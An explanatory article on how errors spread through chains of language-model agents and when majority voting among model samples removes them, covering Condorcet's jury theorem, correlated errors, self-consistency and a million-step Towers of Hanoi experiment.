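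One test counts agents and the other counts final outputs, so their results are not directly comparable. Even so, the effect occurred nearly always in one test and hardly ever in the other, in the same six frameworks, which suggests that how a claim arrives matters at least as much as the layout. A hallucination probably falls somewhere in between, because it has less authority than an instruction but arrives as part of another agent's finished work, where facts normally appear.

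The notice also became more embedded in the team's work over time. In one experiment, the team had completed an average of 1.0 rounds of work containing the error when a correction came at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when it came at step 6. An increase is almost inevitable when the correction comes later. The number of rounds shows how much text someone would have to revisit, but it doesn't measure how hard the later correction was.

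Xie and colleagues try to restore some of the information lost in a handover. A program between the agents splits each message into single claims and records each claim's source and whether it has been confirmed. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the program sends it back for rewriting. In tests with planted false claims, both plain and disguised, the final output was free of the planted claim in 89% of runs with the lightest version of the program and 94% with the strictest, compared with 32% when each agent only reviewed its own message before sending it.

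The strictest version used about 58,000 tokens for each usable result, compared with 13,000 for self-review. Flagging false claims without blocking them barely helped, since only 3% of outputs stayed clean, compared with 2% with no protection. The checks relied on a knowledge base that the researchers built themselves, and the program would do worse on topics outside it.

### Errors that shrink along a chain

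In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors mostly became less serious as agents passed answers along. They ran 500 chains of GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B on ten familiar topics, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Half the chains had two agents and half had three. Each agent received the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer.

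In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769 with three agents and from 0.795 to 0.790 with two. The way the hallucination score works partly explains how answers could contain less hallucination and also be less accurate.

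A program splits each answer into single claims and scores every claim in two ways, by comparing it with a list of reference facts and by asking a language model to judge it. The score from the reference facts is

$$r = \frac{(1-s)+\lambda\psi}{1+\lambda}$$

where $s$ is the claim's similarity to the closest reference fact, $\psi$ measures its resemblance to known patterns of hallucination, and $\lambda$ sets how much that resemblance counts. The formula for $\psi$ gives 0.5 to a claim with zero similarity to every known pattern. If $\lambda$ is 1, a true claim that matches a reference fact exactly therefore still scores 0.25. A true claim that isn't on the list scores higher, because its similarity to the nearest reference fact is lower.

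So a score of 0.422 doesn't mean that 42% of the claims were false. Answers about photosynthesis had an average score of 0.265, even though their factual accuracy was 0.906. An agent can also lower the score without correcting anything if it deletes true details that aren't among the reference facts.

Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims between consecutive answers to see what happened to each one:

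| What the next agent did to a claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected it | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Made it less wrong | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Left the hallucination in place | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Made it worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted it | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Spoiled or needlessly removed a true claim | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed it in some other way | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Corrections outnumber deletions by about three to one, so cutting text is probably not the only reason the score fell. But the categories depend on the same scoring method, and a claim can count as corrected because its wording has moved closer to a reference fact.

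### How much of the improvement came from the handover

Another problem with the main experiment is that GPT-5.3 evidently always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama third. The average score for all GPT-5.3's answers is 0.418, exactly the average for the first agents, and Llama's average is exactly that of the third agents. The score could therefore have fallen along the chain because the later models write lower-scoring answers, even if passing work on had no effect.

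Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders of the three models, which helps to separate the two explanations. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, its answers scored 0.326 and 0.338, depending on the order of the other two. Those scores are 0.08 to 0.09 lower than when it wrote first, so more than half of the main reported fall of 0.15 seems to remain when GPT-5.3 is compared only with itself. Some of that may come from revising a draft, whoever wrote it, since a single model that revised its own answer scored 0.371.

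The loss of accuracy, however, seems to come mostly from the choice of the last model. GPT-5.3's factual accuracy was 0.792 when it wrote first and 0.789 or 0.791 when it wrote last. Accuracy fell to about 0.77 only in the chains that ended with Llama. The data provide little evidence that reducing hallucinations through handovers inevitably lowers accuracy.

### Why the two sets of results differ

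Xie and colleagues tracked whether a single item was still present, while Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over every claim in an answer, and an average can improve while one serious error survives. Jamshidi's table of claims still allows a rough comparison. About 34% of the claims were hallucinations that stayed the same or got worse at the first handover, and about 24% at the second. Including hallucinations that became less wrong but were not corrected raises these figures to 52% and 44%. All four are well below the rate of 0.92 at which the codeword passed along Xie and colleagues' chain.

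The most likely reason is that the next agent could recognize some errors from its training and not others. Any recent model has been trained on a lot of text about photosynthesis and can spot a mistake about it, but no model could tell from its training whether a random codeword was right or whether a fictional team had really moved its data. Whether an error was planted or natural probably matters less, since a planted mistake about photosynthesis should also be easy to notice. Jamshidi and colleagues describe chains with planted errors, which could have tested this, but they don't report separate results for them.

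The agents' inputs also differed. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, every agent received the original prompt, so it could answer from scratch. An agent that receives only a finished paragraph and an instruction to shorten it has much less opportunity to notice a mistake.

On this reading, later models in a chain filter out errors about things they know and pass on the rest. Like the codeword, the opening year of an obscure lighthouse is something they wouldn't know. Models also guess most about rare facts, so handovers protect least against some of the most common hallucinations.

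### What a coordinator changes

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on tasks such as financial analysis, web research, software engineering and planning in Minecraft. They report in the introduction and conclusion that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked without checking one another, but only 4.4 when a central coordinator reviewed their work.

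These numbers don't mean that the team gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues call them trace-level factors. They define them as the extra work that results from failures of coordination between agents, estimated from the tokens in records of each run. A separate, task-level factor compares how often the team and the single agent fail:

$$A_e^{\text{task}} = \frac{1-P_{\text{team}}}{1-P_{\text{single}}}$$

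where $P$ is the share of tasks completed successfully. Kim and colleagues put this factor at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in their paper give slightly lower values, shown in the fourth column:

| Design | How the agents work | Success rate | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Alone | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Separately, with no messages between them | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
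| Centralised | Under a coordinator that checks their work | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | In rounds of discussion | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | Under a coordinator, with some direct messages | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

On average, the independent team failed about 18% more often than a single agent, while the centralised team, which had a coordinator, failed about as often as a single agent. The decentralised team failed least often, although its trace-level factor was almost twice that of the centralised team. The trace-level factor is therefore a poor guide to how often a user gets a wrong result.

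It is also unclear what the factor measures in the independent design. Those agents exchange no messages, and Kim and colleagues count no coordination failures among them. Together, the agents took 58% more turns than a single agent, averaging 11.4 compared with 7.2. None of this obviously explains a factor of 17. When the researchers tried to predict success from all their measurements together, the trace-level factor had no statistically significant effect of its own. They used the same value for a design on every benchmark, so the analysis could hardly have separated the factor from the design's other features.

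Teams with a coordinator made fewer errors of two kinds than independent teams did. They failed to use information that the agents had already established at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 24.1% for independent teams and 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Their rate of contradictions was 9.1%, compared with 16.8% for independent teams. A coordinator can find both kinds of error by comparing the workers' outputs, but that comparison would not reveal a wrong fact that all the workers agree on.

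The benefit also varied greatly between tasks. On financial analysis, where agents can study filings, news and operations separately, the success rate rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% with a coordinator. Even the independent teams did 57% better than the single agent. On the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the one before, success fell from 56.8% for a single agent to 28.2% with a coordinator and 17.0% for the independent teams. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total budget, so each team member had less room to reason. Some of the difference comes from dividing the budget rather than from errors spreading.

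The independent team doesn't combine its answers by majority vote. Its three agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs end to end without comparing them, so one agent's mistake goes into the result even if the other two got the same point right. If two agents wrote that the lighthouse opened in 1874 and one wrote 1871, the combined text would contain both years, whereas a vote would have returned 1874. Kim and colleagues chose this design to measure the effect of parallel work without any correction.

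Neither the factor of 17.2 nor the independent team's low success rate is therefore evidence against voting. The independent design also doesn't lower the success rate of every model. On a web research benchmark, again without a vote, it lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 45% to 35% but raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 40%.

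## Under what conditions does a majority vote remove errors?

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority vote makes a group more reliable than its members. His result, now called the jury theorem, is the usual argument for taking a majority vote among language models.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose $n$ voters choose between two answers, one of which is right, and take $n$ to be odd so that there are no ties. The theorem has two premises:

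- **Competence:** every voter is right with the same probability $p$, and $p$ is above one half.
- **Independence:** whether one voter is right makes no difference to the chance that another is.

The probability that the majority is right is then

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every $k$ that makes a majority. As $n$ grows, $P_n$ rises towards 1.

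If three voters are each independently wrong 20% of the time, all three are wrong with probability $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, and exactly two are wrong with probability $3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8$, or 9.6%. The majority is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time. This falls to 5.8% with five voters and 2.0% with nine.

If votes are independent and each is right with probability $p$, the share of right votes settles near $p$ as the number of voters grows. With many voters, the majority is therefore almost certainly right if $p$ is above one half, but a right majority is very unlikely if $p$ is below one half. For example, nine voters who are each right 20% of the time produce a right majority only 2.0% of the time.

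Equal competence matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a larger group can do worse if its new members are less competent. For example, a voter who is right 95% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two voters who are each right 60% of the time, since that vote is right only 81.6% of the time.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists two further assumptions in the original theorem, that there are exactly two options and that every voter picks one. Both assumptions often fail for language models, because most questions have many possible answers and a model may abstain.

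### More than two answers

*Epistemic democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extended the theorem to plurality voting over many options. This makes the competence premise easier to meet, because a voter only has to choose the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, rather than more than half the time.

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of its samples. What happens next depends on the other 60%:

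| The wrong 60% | One sample is right | Nine votes are right | Very many votes are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six wrong answers with 10% each | 40% | 74% | Nearly 100% |
| One wrong answer with 60% | 40% | 27% | Nearly 0% |

(The 74% was calculated for a program that breaks ties at random.) The model is equally accurate in both rows, but voting reduces only the scattered errors.

In practice, the right answer quite often wins the vote with less than half the samples. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 samples from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, for each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The right answer had more than half the samples on 20% of the problems, but it was the most common answer on 45%. So on more than half of the problems that the vote got right, at least half of the model's samples were wrong.

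The number of votes needed depends on the margin $\gamma$, the gap in probability between the most common answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) includes a proof that $n$ independent votes over $m$ possible answers return the most common one with probability at least

$$1-(m-1)\,e^{-n\gamma^2/2}$$

In the first row of the table, $m$ is 7 and $\gamma$ is 0.3, so 100 votes are enough for a guarantee of about 93%. The bound is loose for small panels, but it shows that close contests need many more votes. Because the bound depends on the square of $\gamma$, a margin one tenth as wide needs 100 times as many votes for the same guarantee.

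The guarantee applies to the most common answer, whether or not it is right. Making a model's samples more varied therefore may not correct its errors. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that variety helps a vote only if it makes the right answer more common than every other answer, and that it can also make the right answer less common.

### Why average accuracy misleads

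A benchmark score is an average over many questions, and it is tempting to put that average into Condorcet's formula as $p$. The prediction can be badly wrong. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, so that it averages 80%. With two possible answers, voting has this effect:

| Votes | Easy four fifths | Hard fifth | All questions | Formula with $p = 0.8$ |
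|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 10.4% | 81.5% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 5.8% | 81.1% | 94.2% |
| 9 | 99.997% | 2.0% | 80.4% | 98.0% |

Nine votes take the model from 80% to 80.4%, when the formula promised 98%. On the easy questions, voting removes almost every error. On the hard ones it removes almost every right answer. With more votes, overall accuracy approaches 80% again, because 80% is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. (That it equals the starting accuracy is a coincidence of the numbers.)

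Accuracy peaks at three votes because the gains run out before the losses do. Two extra voters can change the result only if the earlier vote was decided by a single vote. Going from $2j-1$ voters to $2j+1$ changes the chance of a right majority by

$$P_{2j+1}-P_{2j-1}=\binom{2j-1}{j}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^j\,(2p-1)$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is 0.0475 on the easy questions and 0.16 on the hard ones, so the change in accuracy shrinks much faster on the easy ones as votes are added. Going from one vote to three raises overall accuracy by 3.4 points through the easy questions and lowers it by 1.9 points through the hard ones. Going from three votes to five raises it by 0.5 points through the easy questions and lowers it by 0.9 points through the hard ones.

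Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found this rise and fall in real data and explained it by the mixture of easy and hard questions. They call a question easy if a vote over infinitely many calls would be right, which happens when the right answer is the most common one, and hard if the vote would be wrong. In one test, GPT-3.5 classified 500 claims as supported, refuted, disputed or lacking evidence. The vote's accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls went from 2 to 1,000. On one hard claim, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so more calls made the wrong verdict more likely to win.

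Chen and colleagues also derive a formula for the best number of votes when a set of questions mixes two difficulty levels. For the example in the table, the formula gives 2.95, which matches the peak at three votes.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the result doesn't depend on the model. A majority vote returns the model's most common answer. Better models get that answer wrong less often, but small models still get it wrong on many questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting backfired on 56.6% of 198 graduate-level science questions for one family of small models and on 65.7% for another. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) finds that voting helps on easy questions and is neutral or harmful on hard ones. This second finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the paper sorts the questions by the model's own success rate,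 and a vote is almost bound to do badly where that rate is lowest.

### Independent given the question

The 98% in the table is wrong because it was calculated as if votes were independent across the whole benchmark, when they are independent only for a given question.

When two samples are drawn separately for a given question, an error in the first does not change the chance of an error in the second. But when the question is drawn at random from the mixture and its kind is unknown, an error in the first sample means the question is probably a hard one, and the chance that the second is also wrong rises from 20% to 65%. The correlation between their errors is then 0.56, even though neither sample influenced the other.

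Bay and Yearick measured both kinds of dependence. On the 500 mathematics problems, the success rate on a given problem hardly changed between five separate runs, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.0007 between samples. Across problems, the correlation was 0.40. In four other sets of samples, from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, it was between 0.41 and 0.61. The correlation of 0.56 in the invented example is therefore quite realistic.

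Correlation from shared difficulty is harmless in itself, as long as the average accuracy isn't treated as the accuracy on every question. Any test of whether real voters are independent should first account for this correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) does this by comparing a panel of models with simulated judges whose votes are independent conditional on each item's correct label and difficulty.

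Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows that two samples per question, rather than dozens, can give a developer useful information about the effect of voting on questions with two possible answers. Average accuracy alone does not guarantee any gain from voting. A model that averages 80% might be right 80% of the time on every question, in which case a majority vote over three samples raises accuracy to 89.6%. It might instead always be right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the others, in which case no number of votes changes its accuracy.

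Asking each test question twice helps separate these cases. In the second case, the two answers to a question are always both right or both wrong. Liu proves that, for a model with average accuracy above one half, the results from these pairs guarantee that three votes are more accurate than one exactly when pairs with one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. In the easy-and-hard example, 14% of pairs have one right answer and 13% have none, so a gain is not guaranteed. Liu's bounds place the accuracy of three votes between 77.9% and 85.8%, and the true figure is 81.5%.

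The difference between a question's own accuracy and the average also changes how much a unanimous vote is worth. If both premises hold and neither answer is more likely to be right beforehand, a majority that wins by $d$ votes is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^d}$$

With $p = 0.8$, about one nine-to-nothing vote in 262,000 is wrong. In the easy-and-hard example, a user who doesn't know whether a question is easy or hard should expect about 5% of nine-to-nothing votes to be wrong, because almost all unanimous errors come from the hard fifth of questions. The average accuracy is the same in both cases, and the user sees the same nine-to-nothing vote. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, make the related point that a user can't tell a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one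 by looking at its votes.

A panel can be very reliable even if its members often disagree. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers vote each way in about 61% of cases.

### Can both premises hold at once?

Voters can be dependent even if they never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to assume that voters who don't influence each other are independent, since common causes can affect their votes. For example, jurors may all hear the same lying witness or sit in the same hot room. Agents that work separately may likewise read the same ambiguous prompt, find the same faulty web page, or have learned the same misconception in training.

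Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that holding the common causes fixed, as the previous calculations did with the question, restores independence but leaves the competence premise unjustified.

Once the question, its evidence and everything else that affects more than one voter are fixed, it is reasonable to assume that the voters are independent. But competence then means being right more than half the time on this particular question. An observer can't know that without knowing whether the evidence is misleading, which is hardly possible without knowing the answer. If nine of ten samples give 1871 as the lighthouse's opening year and one gives 1874, an observer can guess that the model answers 1871 about 90% of the time. Its competence on the question is then about 0.9 if 1871 is right and about 0.1 if 1874 is right,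 and the observer can't tell from the votes which year is right.

Suppose instead that the question is drawn at random from a large class. Competence, which nobody can check in the first version of the theorem, is now plausible because misleading questions are presumably a minority. But the independence premise is now known to be false. Dietrich imagines learning that 99 of the first 100 voters are wrong. The evidence is then probably misleading, so the remaining voter is probably wrong too.

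Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, accept the objection and settle for a weaker theorem. They conclude that large crowds can be wrong but do better than small groups. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem still assumes that votes are independent given their common causes, but it replaces competence with a tendency to competence. Voters may be right less than half the time on some questions, but their competence must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups then never do worse than smaller ones. As a group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which voters are right more than half the time, plus half the share on which they are right exactly half the time.

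The model in the easy-and-hard example doesn't meet this premise. Its competence is 0.3 below one half on a fifth of the questions, where it is 0.2, but it is never 0.3 above one half. That is why its accuracy could fall from 81.5% to 80.4% as the panel grew. If its accuracy on the hard questions were 5% instead of 20%, the premise would hold, and its overall accuracy would climb steadily from 77% with one vote towards 80%. So the weaker theorem can justify larger panels, but only for models whose errors fit its premise. In both versions of the example, accuracy approaches 80% rather than 100% as the number of votes grows.

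Developers also have an advantage over Dietrich's observer because they can run a model on test questions with known answers and measure how often its most common answer is right. This gives them a sound estimate for new questions of the same kind, but they can't tell from it whether the vote on any one of those questions is right.

A second reply is that voters may each have their own evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes chemists who each run a separate experiment to test whether a liquid contains some molecule. Unlike jurors, who all interpret the same testimony, each new chemist adds information. This is perhaps the only case where a large enough group could become infallible, but even here the assumptions are questionable, according to the entry, because the liquid's acidity might spoil every test.

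Repeated samples from one model can share the same errors because they come from the same trained network. Agents that search different archives are more independent, unless the archives have copied the same wrong date. Even modest dependence limits how much error a vote can remove. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows, in a standard model of correlated voters, that if errors are positively correlated for a given correct answer, some error remains however large the committee becomes.

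### A reliability claim built on independence

Some developers use Condorcet's formula to make very strong claims. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Lyzr that splits a job into small actions and has several models carry out each one. A program groups the answers by meaning and selects one from the largest group. "Six Sigma" is a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million. Patel and colleagues report that thirteen votes are enough to meet it when each model is wrong 5% of the time.

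The analysis assumes that errors are independent between calls with different random seeds, that each call is wrong less than half the time, and that calls that go wrong don't systematically give the same wrong answer. The result depends mostly on the first assumption. The error bound doesn't need the third, because it counts a vote as a failure whenever most calls are wrong, even if their answers all differ.

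With $p = 0.95$, Condorcet's formula gives an error rate of 0.12% for five votes and about one in a million for thirteen. Patel and colleagues present their defect rates as experimental results, but an appendix explains that they follow directly from the binomial formula. They are therefore predictions that already assume independence and can't be evidence for it. (An actual count would need about a million checked actions to find three or four defects.)

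The paper justifies the independence assumption with different random seeds and temperatures. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so different seeds produce separate draws. Bay and Yearick's correlation of 0.0007 suggests that repeated calls on one question are close to independent. But a seed only affects which answer the program draws, not the probability of each answer. If 1871 has a probability of 90%, it has that probability under every seed.

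The calculation also assumes an error rate of 5% on every action, which is a much stronger assumption than an average of 5%. Suppose that on one action in a thousand, the model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time. These actions add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the average error rate, so a developer would probably never notice them. But the majority of thirteen votes would be wrong on almost all of them, leaving about 990 defects per million actions, nearly 300 times the target.

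Patel and colleagues' own measurements point the same way. They report an error correlation of 0.42, which fell to 0.18 with temperature variation and to 0.08 with models from different families. They also give a formula for correlated voters. It treats a share $\rho$ of actions as ones on which all the calls are right or wrong together:

$$P_{\text{error}} = (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{independent}} + \rho\,(1-p)$$

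The table applies it to thirteen votes from models that are wrong 5% of the time:

| Error correlation | Defects per million |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 |
| 0.08 (different model families) | About 4,000 |
| 0.18 (temperature variation) | About 9,000 |
| 0.42 (before either change) | About 21,000 |

Single calls produce 50,000 errors per million, and at a correlation of 0.08 the vote still removes more than 90% of them. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but the remaining error rate is more than a thousand times the standard.

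The exact figure depends on how the votes depend on one another. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which concerns stock predictions by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, uses a statistical model in which the voters' accuracy varies from question to question along a continuous range. With the same average error and a correlation of 0.08, that model gives about 1,900 defects per million. For the stock predictions, the formula for independent votes gave an expected accuracy of 64.9% for the majority of the three models, but the majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model. The correlation was 0.96, so the effective number of votes was barely above one.

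Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This is an algebra error, because their formula gives one minus the tolerable correlation. The correct limit for thirteen votes is about 0.00005.

They acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the agents share, and they recommend mixing model families to reduce the risk. Their tests used GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash, so thirteen votes would use each model four or five times. The correlation of 0.08 between families wouldn't apply to votes from the same model.

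## Does voting among repeated answers from one model work?

The simplest form of voting is to ask one model the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. The answers are close to independent for a given question, so a large enough vote returns the model's most common answer. How often that answer is right depends heavily on the task. In one experiment, a small model with voting completed a million steps without a mistake. In another, the winning answer was wrong about half the time even when the answers strongly agreed.

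### The original method

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this kind of vote under the name self-consistency. It has three steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Draw many samples for the question, so that the reasoning varies.
3. Ignore the reasoning and take the most common final answer.

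In one test question, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. How far does he travel between the stops? With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted only the 20 miles and answered 40. Two of its samples reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45 and then subtracted 20.

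Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct solutions agree on the final answer even when they get there differently, whereas incorrect ones are less likely to agree. In other words, they expected errors to be scattered. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a vote over 40 samples improved all four of the models they tested:

| Model | One greedy answer | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
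| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

On tests of common sense, voting raised PaLM's score by only about 1 to 6 points. The first 5 or 10 samples usually brought most of the improvement.

Current models solve most problems of this kind on the first attempt, so voting has little to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that with newer models, accuracy levels off after a few samples and sometimes falls when there are many. The paper attributes the fall to noise on problems the model had already solved, but a mixture of easy and hard questions, which caused the same rise and fall in Chen and colleagues' data, is a better explanation. Noise seems unlikely because extra votes make the result more reliable on problems the model usually gets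 right.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can help more on long tasks, where a single error can ruin the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has almost no chance of completing a million steps correctly. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got a small model through a task of that length by voting at every step.

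The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves.

Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent running on GPT-4.1 mini. Each prompt contained the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The agent returned its move and the resulting position, and a program put both into the next agent's prompt. No agent saw the rest of the history, so the context stayed short throughout.

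For each move, the program kept sampling until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. Long replies were a warning sign because they often contained confused, circular reasoning. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

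The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$ and otherwise goes to one particular wrong answer. (This is the worst case, because the wrong votes don't split.) Voting stops when either answer leads by $k$ votes. If the right answer wins after $j$ wrong votes, it must have received $j+k$ votes itself, so that exact sequence of votes has probability

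$$p^{\,j+k}(1-p)^j$$

Now swap every vote in the sequence, right for wrong and wrong for right. This gives a race that the wrong answer wins, and its probability is

$$p^{\,j}(1-p)^{j+k}$$

The winning sequence is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever $j$ is. Every race that the right answer wins has such a mirror image, so the right answer is that many times as likely to win overall. One of the two eventually wins, so the probability that the right answer does is

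$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The formula for the reliability of a majority that wins by $d$ votes has the same form as the formula for a race to a lead of $k$. In the race, voting continues until one answer leads by $k$ votes, a margin the developer chooses.

For a task of $s$ steps, the chance of no error is this probability raised to the power $s$. The table gives the result for 1,048,575 steps:

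| Required lead | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 0% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 8 | 98% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

With $p = 0.99$, each extra vote of lead makes an error at a given step about 99 times less likely, so success jumps from 34% to 99% when the lead goes from three to four. Each step takes only about $k/(2p-1)$ votes on average, or just over four for a lead of $k = 4$. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task twice as long needs hardly any more votes per step.

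Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini on a random sample of steps and estimated that it was accurate enough for a three-vote lead to give at least a 95% chance of success.

### One bad type of step is enough to fail

The formula assumes that $p$ is the same at every step. Suppose that one type of step occurs ten times in the million, and that on these steps the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With a lead of four, the right answer has only a 16% chance of winning each of those races, and it wins all ten about once in 67 million attempts. Increasing the lead to ten lowers its chance of winning each race to less than 2%.

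As with the Six Sigma system, a developer would probably not notice such rare errors in advance. Meyerson and colleagues estimated error rates from 10,000 random steps, and a test of that size would miss all ten bad steps about 91% of the time.

Meyerson and colleagues' own run came close to this kind of failure at step 10,241, which took 18 votes to decide. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the wrong replies they show, the agent mistook disk 14, the first on one list, for the top disk, although disk 2 was on top. It therefore moved disk 13 onto that peg, which the rules forbid.

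The two wrong replies contained the same move but recorded the new position differently, one with disk 13 at the start of the list and the other with it at the end. The program compared moves and positions together, so it counted the replies as different answers and split the votes for the wrong move. If it had compared only the moves, the vote would have been closer. Further samples confirmed that the right answer was the most common.

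Discarding suspicious replies also removed some of the repeated errors, but not all. If all steps were equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole run. They were both wrong on many more when the program accepted long replies and repaired faulty formatting instead of discarding those replies.

The experiment is strong evidence that voting can remove occasional slips on a very large scale. But the puzzle was unusually well suited to the method because the prompt included a strategy that reduced every move to a few simple checks. A question such as when the Port Ellery lighthouse opened can't be split into easier steps. If a model has learned the wrong year, voting until one answer leads by three votes will select that year.

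### Strong agreement on wrong answers

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* found that voting lowered two small models' accuracy on most questions in GPQA Diamond, a difficult set of graduate-level science questions, but slightly raised their average accuracy. With 64 votes, Qwen2.5 7B went from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama 3 8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. The averages rose because gains of up to 70 percentage points on a minority of questions outweighed the more numerous losses.

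*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examines whether agreement among samples indicates a correct answer. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants drew 50 samples for each of their assigned questions from models in the GPT-4.1 family, for a total of 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

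In 77% of GPQA cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on an answer. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so strong agreement made an answer only slightly more likely to be right.

The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, they used. Ding therefore repeated part of the study with 48 questions, a single prompt and a version of the model identified by its date. On average, 89% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, compared with 82% for GPT-4.1 mini, but each model's majority answer was right 48% of the time. This smaller test supports the main finding that GPT-4.1 repeated itself more without being more accurate.

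A more important limitation is that the prompts for GPT-4.1 didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, which is the first step of Wang and colleagues' method. When participants added that request for GPT-4.1 mini, the error rate among answers with strong agreement fell from 39% to 28%. The 48% figure therefore probably overstates how often self-consistency fails when developers use it as designed.

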